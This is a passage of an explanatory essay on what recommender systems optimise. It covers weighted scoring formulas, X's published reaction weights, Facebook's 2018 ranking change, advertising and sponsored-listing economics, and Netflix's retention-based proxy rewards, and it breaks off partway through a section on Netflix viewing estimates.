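# Whose objectives recommender systems optimise, and whether user endorsement could replace engagement

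## What does a recommender optimise, and who sets its target?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. The items may be posts, films, songs, products, job openings or other people. Recommenders order the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, the home pages of Netflix and YouTube, the product suggestions on Amazon and the profiles on dating apps. One service usually runs several recommenders, with separate systems for the main feed, notifications, advertisements and suggested accounts.

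The technique dates from the mid-1990s. GroupLens, one of the earliest systems, helped people find posts worth reading on Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum. It asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and predicted each reader's ratings from those of people with similar taste. Netflix later did much the same with star ratings. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop of researchers, journalists and platform staff. Designers therefore turned to what users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product.

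Once recommenders relied on behaviour instead of ratings, somebody had to decide which behaviours to count and how much weight to give each. A recommender's target is the quantity that engineers build or tune it to increase. The target may differ from what is good for the user, and how much it differs depends partly on who earns money when the user makes a choice.

### How a feed gets its order

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of academics and industry practitioners, divides a recommender's work into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the service's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, to a number that a slower, more careful model can handle. On a social platform that is a few hundred, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation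 Algorithms*. Ranking scores each candidate and sorts the list. Re-ranking then adjusts the order, for instance so that a single author does not fill the screen.

The target enters mainly at the ranking stage. For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this user is to react in various ways: to click, like, reply, keep watching, or hide the item. The estimate rests on how similar users reacted to similar items. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

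score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

This weighted sum is the scoring formula. X (2026) outlines a complete one in a description of its "For You" feed, published alongside the code. The model predicts fifteen reactions, including likes, replies, reposts, clicks on the author's profile and time spent on the post. Blocking, muting or reporting an author carries a negative weight, so a post that will probably provoke one of these reactions ranks lower. The system scores each post independently of the other candidates, then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

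An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a feed has to rank two posts. Post A insults a politician, and Post B is a friend's holiday photograph. A like has a weight of 1, and muting the author has a weight of −10. A reply has a weight of 10 in one version of the formula and 2 in the other.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of muting the author | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 2 |
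|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (insult) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | **0.85** | 0.05 |
| Post B (photograph) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.39 | **0.23** |

In the first version Post A's score is 0.05 + 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.85, and the insult goes on top. In the second it is 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.05, and the photograph wins easily. The order flips when a reply is worth 4.25 likes. Nothing about the user or the posts has changed, and the predictions are equally accurate in both versions. (Real probabilities are mostly lower than these. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are recommended, by the Knight First Amendment Institute's figures, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.)

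Better prediction does not settle what a feed should contain. X reports that it has removed every hand-made feature from its system and lets the model learn relevance from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. The final step is still a weighted sum, and the data alone do not determine how many likes a reply is worth. At Facebook, people set these weights by hand. In 2018 the company introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and other responses, adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting. A model trained on engagement should already have learned whether a user responds more to friends than to brands, so the Knight First Amendment Institute essay interprets the adjustment as a deliberate choice to favour friends and family, even with some loss of short-term engagement.

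Some services replace the fixed sum with a neural network that produces the score directly. Moehring and colleagues explain that staff must still assign a value to each kind of past behaviour before the network can learn to predict those values.

### The score, the launch test and the revenue

The common complaint that "platforms maximise engagement" is ambiguous. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a day of discussion with staff from seven large platforms, distinguishes several places in a company where something is maximised. Three of them are enough for most purposes.

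The lowest-level target is each item's score, which decides what one person sees at one moment. The next level is the metric a team uses to decide whether to launch a change. The team runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of the service, typically for one or two weeks, and compares clicks, views or some measure of quality. Many teams also keep a group of users on the old version for six to twelve months to see whether the gains last. The top-level targets are the figures the whole company pursues, such as revenue and the number of daily users.

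These levels can diverge. YouTube once lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. A team that judged the change by watch time after two weeks would probably have scrapped it, although it served the company's interest.

A company can put revenue directly into the scoring formula for an advertisement or a product with a known profit margin, but it has no good way to measure how showing an ordinary post to one person affects the year's revenue. Engagement can be measured immediately for every item, so companies use it as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Even the companies are uncertain exactly how engagement relates to their goals. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus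 on how to find the weights that would keep the most users over the long run. Experiments to find them would have to be large, long and numerous, and ordinary usage data don't separate the effect of the feed from differences between the people who use it.

Different people set the target at each level. Engineers choose weights, product managers choose launch metrics, and executives answer to investors for revenue. The incentives mostly run from the top down. Moehring and colleagues describe investors rewarding companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers, and companies rewarding product teams for short-term gains in usage. Users have no part in these decisions. They supply the behaviour the model learns from, and most services offer some settings, but operators at the Partnership on AI workshop reported that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. Moehring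 and colleagues want platforms to publish both their weights and the metrics they use to judge their teams. X's description gives the form of the weighted sum but not the values of the weights.

### What a user does, says and is later glad of

Engagement is recorded behaviour towards an item, such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent watching. Retention is whether users come back to the service or keep their subscription. Both are easy to count. User welfare is how well off the service leaves its users, and no single metric measures it.

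Several ways of finding out what a person wants fall between what companies can count and what might matter. Economists call a preference revealed when they infer it from what a person does, and a stated preference is what the person says when asked, in a survey or through a setting. The distinction is not sharp, since Moehring and colleagues class purchases with stated preferences because buying is an explicit act, while economists treat a purchase as the textbook case of a revealed preference. Endorsement is a person's judgement, after the event, that they are glad to have seen or chosen something.

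A man tells a video app that he would like more cooking lessons. That is his stated preference. At eleven at night he watches forty minutes of strangers shouting at each other in car parks. The app records high engagement, and on the revealed-preference reading he wanted the shouting. He opens the app again the next evening, which adds to its retention figures. When someone asks him about it a week later, he wishes he had skipped the car parks and is glad he saw a six-minute video on sharpening knives, which he had nearly scrolled past. He therefore endorses a video that hardly registered in the engagement figures. His welfare is a further matter, since he could be sincerely glad of bad advice. It depends on whether he slept, whether he now cooks more, and whether the knife video was correct.

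Engagement and later judgement also diverge among real users. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they afterwards tell the company they dislike them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) treats it as a warning sign when meaningful numbers of users regret their time on a platform, because its design is then failing their long-term preferences.

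Much of the technical literature overlooks these distinctions. It usually describes a recommender as estimating what users prefer and then giving it to them, which suggests that it serves their welfare. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that this description gets its moral force from an old economic theory in which choice reveals preference and satisfied preference amounts to welfare. Behavioural scientists and philosophers have spent decades exposing that theory's flaws, and in Khosrowi and Beck's view recommender research has not replaced it with anything coherent. Clicks could still carry some information about what is good for people, but the criticism means that calling a higher click rate a benefit to the user requires further argument.

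### Who pays, and where that leaves the user

A user can stand in three positions towards a recommender, and each gives the company a different reason to care about the user's satisfaction.

Many services charge users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that companies therefore tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits, because those figures represent the attention they have to sell. Economists who study platforms that bring several groups together call the group that pays little or nothing the "subsidy side". *Patterns of Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Burke and Abdollahpouri, 2017) gives an example that doesn't involve advertising, the booking site OpenTable, where diners reserve for free and restaurants pay for each reservation.

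In other services, the users themselves pay, through a subscription or a purchase. Dissatisfied users can cancel, which ties revenue to satisfaction more directly, but only to the extent that they do cancel.

The user may also be a matching party, someone whom the service recommends to other users, as on dating and job sites. A match needs the consent of both sides, so a list that perfectly fits one user's tastes can still be useless if nobody on it would reply. It therefore makes sense to recommend one person to another only if the interest is likely to be mutual, which the research literature calls reciprocal recommendation.

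| Service | Who pays | Event that earns money | Success for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social feed | Advertisers | The user sees or clicks an advertisement | News of friends, useful or enjoyable posts, no regret about the time |
| Streaming service | Subscribers, plus advertisers on cheaper plans | A subscription starts or renews | Films or music worth the evening |
| Shop with sponsored listings | Shoppers, and sellers who want a better position | A sale, or a click on a sponsored listing | The right product at a fair price |
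| Dating app | Some of the users | A user buys or renews a subscription or an extra feature | A good relationship, and no further need of the app |
| Job board | Employers | An employer posts a listing, or a candidate clicks on it or applies | A job that suits the person and lasts |

In every row, the event that earns money is different from the user's success. The two are closest in the shop, when a shopper buys something and is content with it, but even there a sponsored click earns money whether or not the product is good.

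Real services combine these positions. LinkedIn shows its members advertisements, sells some of them a premium subscription, and presents their profiles to recruiters, so the same person can be audience, customer and candidate in one session. X's code combines the positions to a lesser degree within a single feed. One module inserts advertisements among the posts, a filter removes paywalled posts that the user can't access, and another component suggests accounts to follow, which makes each user a possible item in somebody else's feed. Such a service has several targets, and the company has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

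In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith, an engineer who once built a job recommender, argues that differences between recommenders come from who pays and what success means, and have almost nothing to do with technology. But according to the Partnership on AI account, engagement suits organisations funded by subscriptions or philanthropy as well as those funded by advertising, because nobody uses a system they don't engage with. Even the BBC, a public broadcaster, has relied on it. Both views can be right, since any operator has reason to want some engagement, while the business model affects how much more it wants, of which kind, and what it will sacrifice to get it.

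### Research on recommenders that serve several parties

Researchers long judged recommenders almost entirely by how well they predicted users' tastes. In *Recommendations with a Purpose*, Jannach and Adomavicius looked at 63 papers from two years of the field's main conference and found that about 85% used some measure of predictive accuracy. They object that accuracy may not reflect the purpose of either the user or the company. A streaming service can also benefit when viewers watch more films, even if they are no more satisfied.

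Their remedy is to start with the goal and work down to the metrics. A music service might want more revenue through loyal customers. The purpose of its recommender would then be to increase monthly renewals, its task might be to find artists the listener does not know but will probably like, and the metrics would include novelty and renewals. The listener plausibly gains too. If a shop wants more profit, the same method produces a recommender that steers people towards high-margin items that are still a tolerable match. Customers who assume these are the most relevant products may keep making slightly worse purchases and eventually tire of the shop.

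This line of work has been called multistakeholder recommendation since 2017. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, in *Multistakeholder Recommendation*, define a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the delivery of recommendations. They concentrate on consumers, who receive the recommendations, providers, who supply the items, and the organisation that runs the system. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, add more distant stakeholders, such as the songwriter who earns royalties when a service recommends somebody else's recording, the children whose teacher picks books from a recommended list, and the agency that polices discrimination in hiring. They want each group's outcomes measured separately, since the average over all users can be high while one group does badly.

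There is much less agreement on what should happen when the groups' interests conflict. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz of Google observe that most practical systems avoid the question by choosing the best items for each user in isolation. This neglects the effect on creators, whose costs and incentives determine what will be available to recommend in future, so a policy that seems to benefit users now can leave them worse off later. They propose modelling everyone's incentives and stating openly, in a single function, how much each party's benefit counts. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) raises the prior question of who writes such a function. It argues that if the designers both define and evaluate the social good, they get the good as they understand it, so users and creators should take part as full co-designers.

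Companies already make these trade-offs, mostly without saying so. Burke and colleagues found an exception at the bottom of a Spotify help page, where the company says it puts listener satisfaction first, but that in some cases the cost of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, may influence what it recommends.

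## What does a recommender optimise when advertisers or sellers pay?

The advertising revenue of a free feed is the product of five numbers:

revenue = users × sessions per user × items seen per session × ads per item × price per ad

Suppose a small social network has a million users a day. Each opens the app five times and sees sixty items per visit, with one ad for every ten items. Advertisers pay half a cent per showing. The network shows 30 million ads and earns $150,000 a day, or 15 cents per user. The table changes one number at a time.

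| Term | Start | After the change | What might cause it | Daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,020,000 | Fewer people quit | $153,000 |
| Sessions per user | 5 | 6 | One more notification works | $180,000 |
| Items per session | 60 | 75 | The next video starts by itself | $187,500 |
| Ads per item | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 | The company adds slots | $187,500 |
| Price per ad | 0.5 cents | 0.6 cents | Better guesses about who will buy | $180,000 |

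None of the terms measures whether users were glad of what they saw. The first three measure attention. The fifth also depends on attention, because the company uses what people click and watch to learn who will buy what. Only the fourth can rise without more attention, and raising it makes the feed worse for users.

The third term also affects which content earns ad revenue. A user who spends six minutes on one long post sees no ads, while a user who spends six minutes on ten-second clips sees 36 clips and three or four ads. The first term gives some protection, because the platform loses about $55 a year when a user quits.

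These invented figures are fairly close to the real ones. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) puts spending on social media advertising in 2025 at more than $200 billion, and the number of users at more than five billion, who spend over two hours a day on user-made content. That is roughly $40 per user per year, or about five cents per hour of attention, so a platform needs a great many hours of attention to earn substantial revenue.

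### The weights that Twitter and X published

The formula that scores an ordinary post uses predicted reactions as a proxy for revenue, not revenue itself. In March 2023 Twitter, as X was then called, became the first major platform to publish how much each reaction counts. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered this formula the most important part of the release. Twitter had to publish the weights separately from the code because it adjusted them too often to keep them there.

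Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists all ten weights. A reply carried 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the original poster joined in. X next published working weights on 13 August 2026, in a configuration file added to its public code. The second column of figures below comes from Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code.

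| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 if user and author follow each other |
| Following the author | none listed | 4 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | none listed | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | none listed | 20 |
| Each second spent on the post | none listed | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
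| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

In X's code, the weight for reports multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of people who already have. X's engineers added a comment to explain this the day after the file came out, because people had divided the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, and its larger weight only partly makes up for that, so the report term typically takes away less than half of what the like term adds.

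They also express choices about what to encourage. Narayanan approved of the 2023 formula for apparently leaving out how long people pause on a post, since people slow down for trash that they would never like or share. X now counts that time. Each second has a tiny weight, but 125 predicted seconds contribute as much as a like predicted with certainty.

Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into engaging, because angry replies brought people more of the same. Bier was responding to a study that found X's feed amplifying posts at odds with users' own values. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier claimed that a change in July had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, though the reporter's own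 feed suggested otherwise. Bier described the change as a 15-fold boost for friends' posts. The code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which quadruples it, and does so only for original posts by people the user follows who follow back.

In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who read the December 2026 code, found that X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, the ranker should ignore predicted replies to these posts, but a switch is missing from the public code, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule is in force. Measured in likes, the penalty for "not interested" has shrunk since August, from 86 to 79. Its weight grew to −55.72, but the weight of a like rose proportionally more, to 0.708.

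Advertisers have a more direct influence after posts are ranked. X's default ad module separates posts it classifies as safe for brands from the rest, and can then reorder ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside suitable ones.

It is unclear how much such releases explain. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found thirteen places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The gaps were concentrated in the parts that filter and rank posts. The August 2026 release filled in many of the numbers, but X held back the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X said spammers would exploit them, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Outsiders also cannot confirm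 that the published code is the code X runs.

Other large feeds disclose less. Since 2023, Meta has published "system cards" that list the signals and predictions behind each part of Facebook and Instagram, but not their weights. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in January 2025 that watch time, likes and sends to friends matter most there. For TikTok, the best evidence is a leaked internal document that the *New York Times* described in December 2021. It gives a similar weighted formula, in simplified form, based on likes, comments and playing time, and names retention and time spent as the goals. Outsiders may soon learn less from these formulas. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is merging large language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising.

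### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook provides the best record of what changing a recommender's weights can do. When it introduced "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018, Zuckerberg said publicly that people would probably spend less time on the site, but that the time would be more valuable. In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* reported on internal documents that showed another motive. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

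In the new score, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. Before the adjustment for closeness, a one-in-fifty chance of a substantial comment (0.6 points) therefore scored higher than a one-in-two chance of a like (0.5 points). The system also counted the reactions a post would probably get after friends reshared it to their own friends.

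People write long comments both when they are fond of someone and when they are furious. Facebook's data scientists wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. European political parties told the company's researchers that the new ranking had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

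This evidence is testimony and correlation, and political parties have other reasons to become more hostile. But publishers and politicians watch what spreads and make more of it, so changing the ranking weights changes which posts get written as well as the order they appear in. An A/B test would miss most of the effect on what gets written, because both groups of users see posts from the same pool.

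Facebook staff proposed removing the extra credit for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company removed it for political and health content in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other subjects if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, a score that had begun two years earlier as a proxy for something good.

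From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Its data scientists found in 2019 that posts which drew many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company reduced the angry face's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021, from internal documents, that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. The extra weight had apparently not been increasing activity.

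### Attention as a budget

The Facebook episode suggests incompetence as much as greed. Economists ask what a competent platform would do if it cared only about advertising revenue. In Chen and colleagues' model, each minute of attention lowers the viewer's utility, whatever is on the screen. Content on a subject that interests the viewer also gives a benefit equal to its quality times how much the viewer cares about quality. Ads and content on other subjects give no benefit.

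Some invented numbers show how this limits the platform. Suppose the viewer values a minute of their time at 4 and each unit of content quality at 2. If quality is 3, a minute of content leaves the viewer 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 ahead, and a minute of ads leaves them 4 behind, so they will accept at most one minute of ads for every two of content. If quality rises to 4, a minute of content leaves the viewer 4 ahead, so the platform can show more ads, up to one minute for every minute of content.

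Quality depends on creators, who in the model work harder when more people see their posts. The platform can therefore sell a minute of attention to an advertiser or give it to a creator as a reward, and it earns the most by doing some of each. The feed that maximises revenue includes some posts that are not worth the viewer's time, because the exposure makes a talented creator try harder, which gives better posts to other viewers who like that creator's subject. Creators of low ability get no exposure.

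The model also predicts that a platform which earns more per ad will pay creators in cash and keep users' attention for advertisers. Its recommendations then become more accurate, because it no longer needs to show people posts they don't want. Chen and colleagues conclude that rules against targeted advertising could make recommendations worse by encouraging platforms to reward creators with attention instead of cash.

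Viewers in this model know what they like and stop scrolling when the feed is no longer worth it. Even without addiction or weakness of will, the platform's aim differs from each viewer's. If some viewers kept scrolling after the feed stopped being worth it, as many people say they do, the platform could presumably show more ads and worse posts.

### Shops and search pages where sellers pay

Sellers pay to be near the top of a shop's results because that is where customers look. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that recorded what a large group of Amazon customers saw and chose and found that they seldom look past the first couple of results. A platform that controls those positions can steer sales towards the sellers that earn it the most. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani,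 2023) cites economic work in which platforms favour suppliers that bring them more revenue or cheaper content, and one model in which a platform deliberately recommends bad matches to make more money from the market.

But a shopper can ignore the advice. In *Optimal Recommender System Design*, Lee (2021) works out how far that protects people, using the example of a shopper looking for bug spray on Amazon. There are two products, and each has a less than even chance of suiting the shopper. The shopper gains as much from a good match as they lose from a bad one, so without advice they should buy neither. Amazon knows which products would suit them and has one sponsored place to sell.

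If Amazon simply sells the sponsored place to the highest bidder, shoppers can't tell from the placement whether the product will work for them, so they ignore it and sellers have no reason to bid. Amazon must therefore favour products that fit. One way is to hold an auction that gives sellers a discount when their product suits the shopper. The seller of a well-matched product can then win while paying less, and the sponsored place becomes worth looking at.

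But Amazon only has to make its advice good enough for shoppers to follow. Suppose each spray has a one-in-five chance of suiting a shopper. Out of 100 shoppers, 36 will have at least one product that suits them. If Amazon recommends a good match to all 36, it can also recommend a bad match to 36 of the others, and following its advice is still no worse on average than buying nothing. At that limit, the sponsored product suits half the shoppers who are sent to it, and sellers and Amazon take the whole benefit of Amazon's knowledge, leaving shoppers as a group with none.

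The protection comes from shoppers' willingness to leave without buying, so it is weakest for things they must buy anyway. Someone who needs a phone charger today will follow any recommendation that is slightly better than chance. Lee shows that in this situation, a recommender designed for overall welfare would give more weight to fit than one designed for revenue. Shoppers would be better off, but the combined earnings of the platform and sellers would be lower.

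Real shoppers also can't see how often the advice is wrong, and may take years to notice that it is getting worse. In its 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more irrelevant ads in search results because the ads earned more than the worse shopping experience cost the company. Amazon disputes the agency's account. If that account is accurate, Amazon weighed the same trade-off as in Lee's model and concluded that it could profitably show more irrelevant ads.

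### How many users extra ads drive away

The argument that users restrain these firms depends on how many users leave when the service gets worse. Short tests give the wrong answer because people take time to change their habits. Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran one of the few experiments long enough to measure this, which Huang, Reiley and Riabov describe in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018). Pandora randomly divided almost 35 million listeners into groups that heard different numbers of ads for 21 months, with the highest group hearing more than twice as many ads as the lowest.

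Each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by about 2%. The effect was nearly linear, with no threshold below which ads did no harm. People also listened on fewer days, and some stopped altogether. The full effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown, so the two-week tests of heavier ad loads that companies commonly run show only a small part of the loss in listening.

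Even the full effect on listening is a weak restraint on advertising. If a station goes from four ads an hour to five, it plays 25% more ads to an audience that listens 2% less, so the number of ads heard rises by about 22%. The change loses money only if the price per ad falls by more than 18%. Some of the irritated listeners also bought Pandora's ad-free subscription, which further reduced the loss.

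Google found a stronger restraint in a different term of its search revenue formula, how often people click on ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, three Google employees, report in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015) that people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads, and that people who see useful ones click more later. Search advertisers pay by the click, so a bad ad reduces what Google earns from later ads. Google gave quality more influence in its ad auction and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages, expecting to lose no revenue in the long run.

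Both experiments varied the ads but not the recommender. People recognise an annoying ad at once and can leave, but a post that angers them may keep them longer. In that case, the company's figures improve even though there is a problem.

### The defence of advertising

Advertising lets people use a service without paying, including many who could not afford to. Facebook has kept a random group of users free of ads for years, and Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024). They asked about 53,000 users, some with ads and some without, how much money they would need to give up Facebook for a month, and paid some of them to do it. The median answer was about $32, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The results rule out ads reducing the value the typical user gets from Facebook by more than a tenth. Either people hardly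 mind the ads, or some ads are useful enough to make up for the rest.

The $32 a month looks like an excellent bargain for users, since a social media user brings in only about $40 a year. The comparison needs care because the median user in the study is not the average user in the world, and people may want to be on Facebook mainly because everyone they know is there. Because both groups saw posts ranked by the same engagement-driven recommender, the experiment measures how the ads themselves affect users, but not how much worse off users are with a feed built to sell ads.

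Defenders also point out that people choose this content. Calvano and colleagues describe a field experiment at a large German news outlet in which readers engaged more with articles an algorithm picked for them than with those chosen by professional editors. An engagement-based feed finds amateur astronomers and people who restore old tractors an audience that no editor would have given them. X users who dislike the result can switch to a feed of the accounts they follow.

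That argument would be stronger if the options were presented more equally. X opens on the "For You" feed by default, and operators told the Partnership on AI workshop that hardly anyone changes a setting. People who never switch may be content or may never have thought about it, and a company that earns the same either way has little reason to find out.

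## Does a subscription make the recommender serve its users?

Netflix charges its subscribers by the month, and someone who watches an extra hour pays nothing more for it. What a subscriber is worth to the company depends on how long they stay:

revenue per subscriber = monthly fee × number of months before cancelling

If a subscription costs $15 a month and 2% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 50 months and pays $750. If cancellations fall to 1.9%, the average stay rises to almost 53 months and the total to about $789. Extra viewing adds to revenue only if it makes people stay longer. An evening that the user regrets can still earn money for a free feed, but it earns Netflix nothing extra and may lead the user to cancel sooner.

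This is a good argument for paying, but it assumes that Netflix can aim its recommender at renewal and that people renew because the service is good for them, and both assumptions are only partly true.

### Why renewal is a poor training signal

Netflix has long judged changes to its recommender partly by retention. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, described A/B tests focused on member retention and medium-term engagement. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, a 2024 post on the company's engineering blog, Pan, Tang and colleagues call retention the company's "north star" but say that optimising for it alone is impractical.

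A member may scroll past thousands of titles between bills, but renewing or cancelling provides only one yes-or-no signal about all of them. Members nearly always renew, whatever the home page looked like that month. When they cancel, the cause may be a lost job, a price rise or the end of the one series they joined to watch.

Even comparing two whole versions of the recommender takes a lot of people. To detect a fall in monthly cancellations from 2% to 1.9%, Netflix would need roughly 300,000 subscribers in each group by the usual statistical rules, and would have to wait a month for all of them to reach a billing date. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with staff of 15 online platforms, also finds that a test of ordinary length can't measure retention accurately when people decide whether to renew at fixed intervals,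 such as every 30 days.

Old records of which kinds of viewing tend to come before a renewal are a misleading guide to what makes subscribers renew. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) explains why. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to renew, so the records exaggerate how much an extra hour of viewing increases the chance of renewal. A change can even appear to raise renewals when it lowers them. Suppose a change leads 90 contented subscribers to watch an hour more each week, and 10 wavering ones to watch half an hour less. Total viewing rises by 85 hours a week, which would suggest more renewals, but Netflix loses some of the ten wavering subscribers.

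Their remedy uses the company's archive of past A/B tests. The groups in each test had the same amount of free time on average, so any difference in their renewals came from the change being tested. Analysts can use these tests to estimate which shifts in short-term behaviour lead to shifts in retention, but they need a great many because most tests barely change anything.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared predictions from the first 14 days of Netflix tests with the results at 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but agreement is easy when neither reading finds an effect. The 14-day predictions would have missed at least a fifth of the changes that had proved beneficial by day 63.

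### The proxy reward

Netflix therefore trains its recommender on a proxy reward, a score calculated from what a member does with a recommended title. In outline, the system identifies the member, chooses titles to show, records the response and learns to choose titles with a higher expected reward. Pan and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on whether the member played a title, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up.

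They do not publish the formula. In the made-up version below, a play earns 1 point, finishing earns 4 more, and a thumbs-up earns another 5.

| | Chance of a play | Chance of finishing, once played | Chance of a thumbs-up, once played | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller with a lurid picture | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Family drama | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.20 | **0.29** |

A recommender trained on plays alone would put the thriller first. Pan and colleagues warn that optimising too heavily for click rates promotes such clickbait at the expense of long-term satisfaction. With the fuller reward, the drama ranks first, although fewer people start it.

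The more informative responses arrive late or never. A member may take weeks to finish a series, and many finish without rating anything. If Netflix waited for these responses, the recommender would be out of date and especially bad at recommending new releases. So a second model predicts the missing responses from what the member has done so far, and the reward combines observed and predicted behaviour. If someone watches three episodes in two days, the model predicts a high chance that they will finish the series, and the recommender learns from that prediction straight away.

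Staff then refine the reward by trial and error. They guess that some behaviour indicates satisfaction, add it to the reward, retrain the recommender and run an A/B test. Sometimes a model earns more of the proxy reward, but the A/B test shows no gain, or even a loss, in the measures of long-term satisfaction. Netflix takes this as a sign that the reward is wrong and adjusts it. This correction is the method's main advantage over a fixed scoring formula, but it works only as well as the A/B test measures satisfaction.

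Netflix's newest published ranker keeps this approach. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model that takes a member's viewing history as text and ranks the whole catalogue. If the model were trained only to imitate past viewing, it might favour binge-watching over discovery. Netflix therefore gives more weight to training examples that, according to separate reward models, encourage members to return, explore more of the catalogue or keep watching over time. In a four-week test on about a tenth of Netflix's traffic, the new ranker raised the company's core metric by 0.006%, which was statistically significant at Netflix's size.

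A second set of rewards shifts recommendations between films, series, games, live events and podcasts, and between new and old titles, to meet business objectives. A subscriber who has never wanted a game from Netflix may therefore see one because the company wants an audience for its games. Even without advertisers, the recommender is partly optimised for things that the company wants and the subscriber did not ask for.

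The proxy reward is still closer to endorsement than a click is. A thumbs-up after the credits is a judgement by someone who has seen the whole film. Finishing is weaker evidence, because people sometimes finish a mystery series they dislike just to find out who did it.

### How much viewing the recommender adds

Netflix researchers estimated the value of personalised recommendations by modelling the viewing of about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a user chooses one of the roughly 7,000 titles in the American catalogue each day or watches nothing. A title's appeal combines how well it fits the user's viewing history, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and chance. The bonus depends on how prominently Netflix recommends the title.

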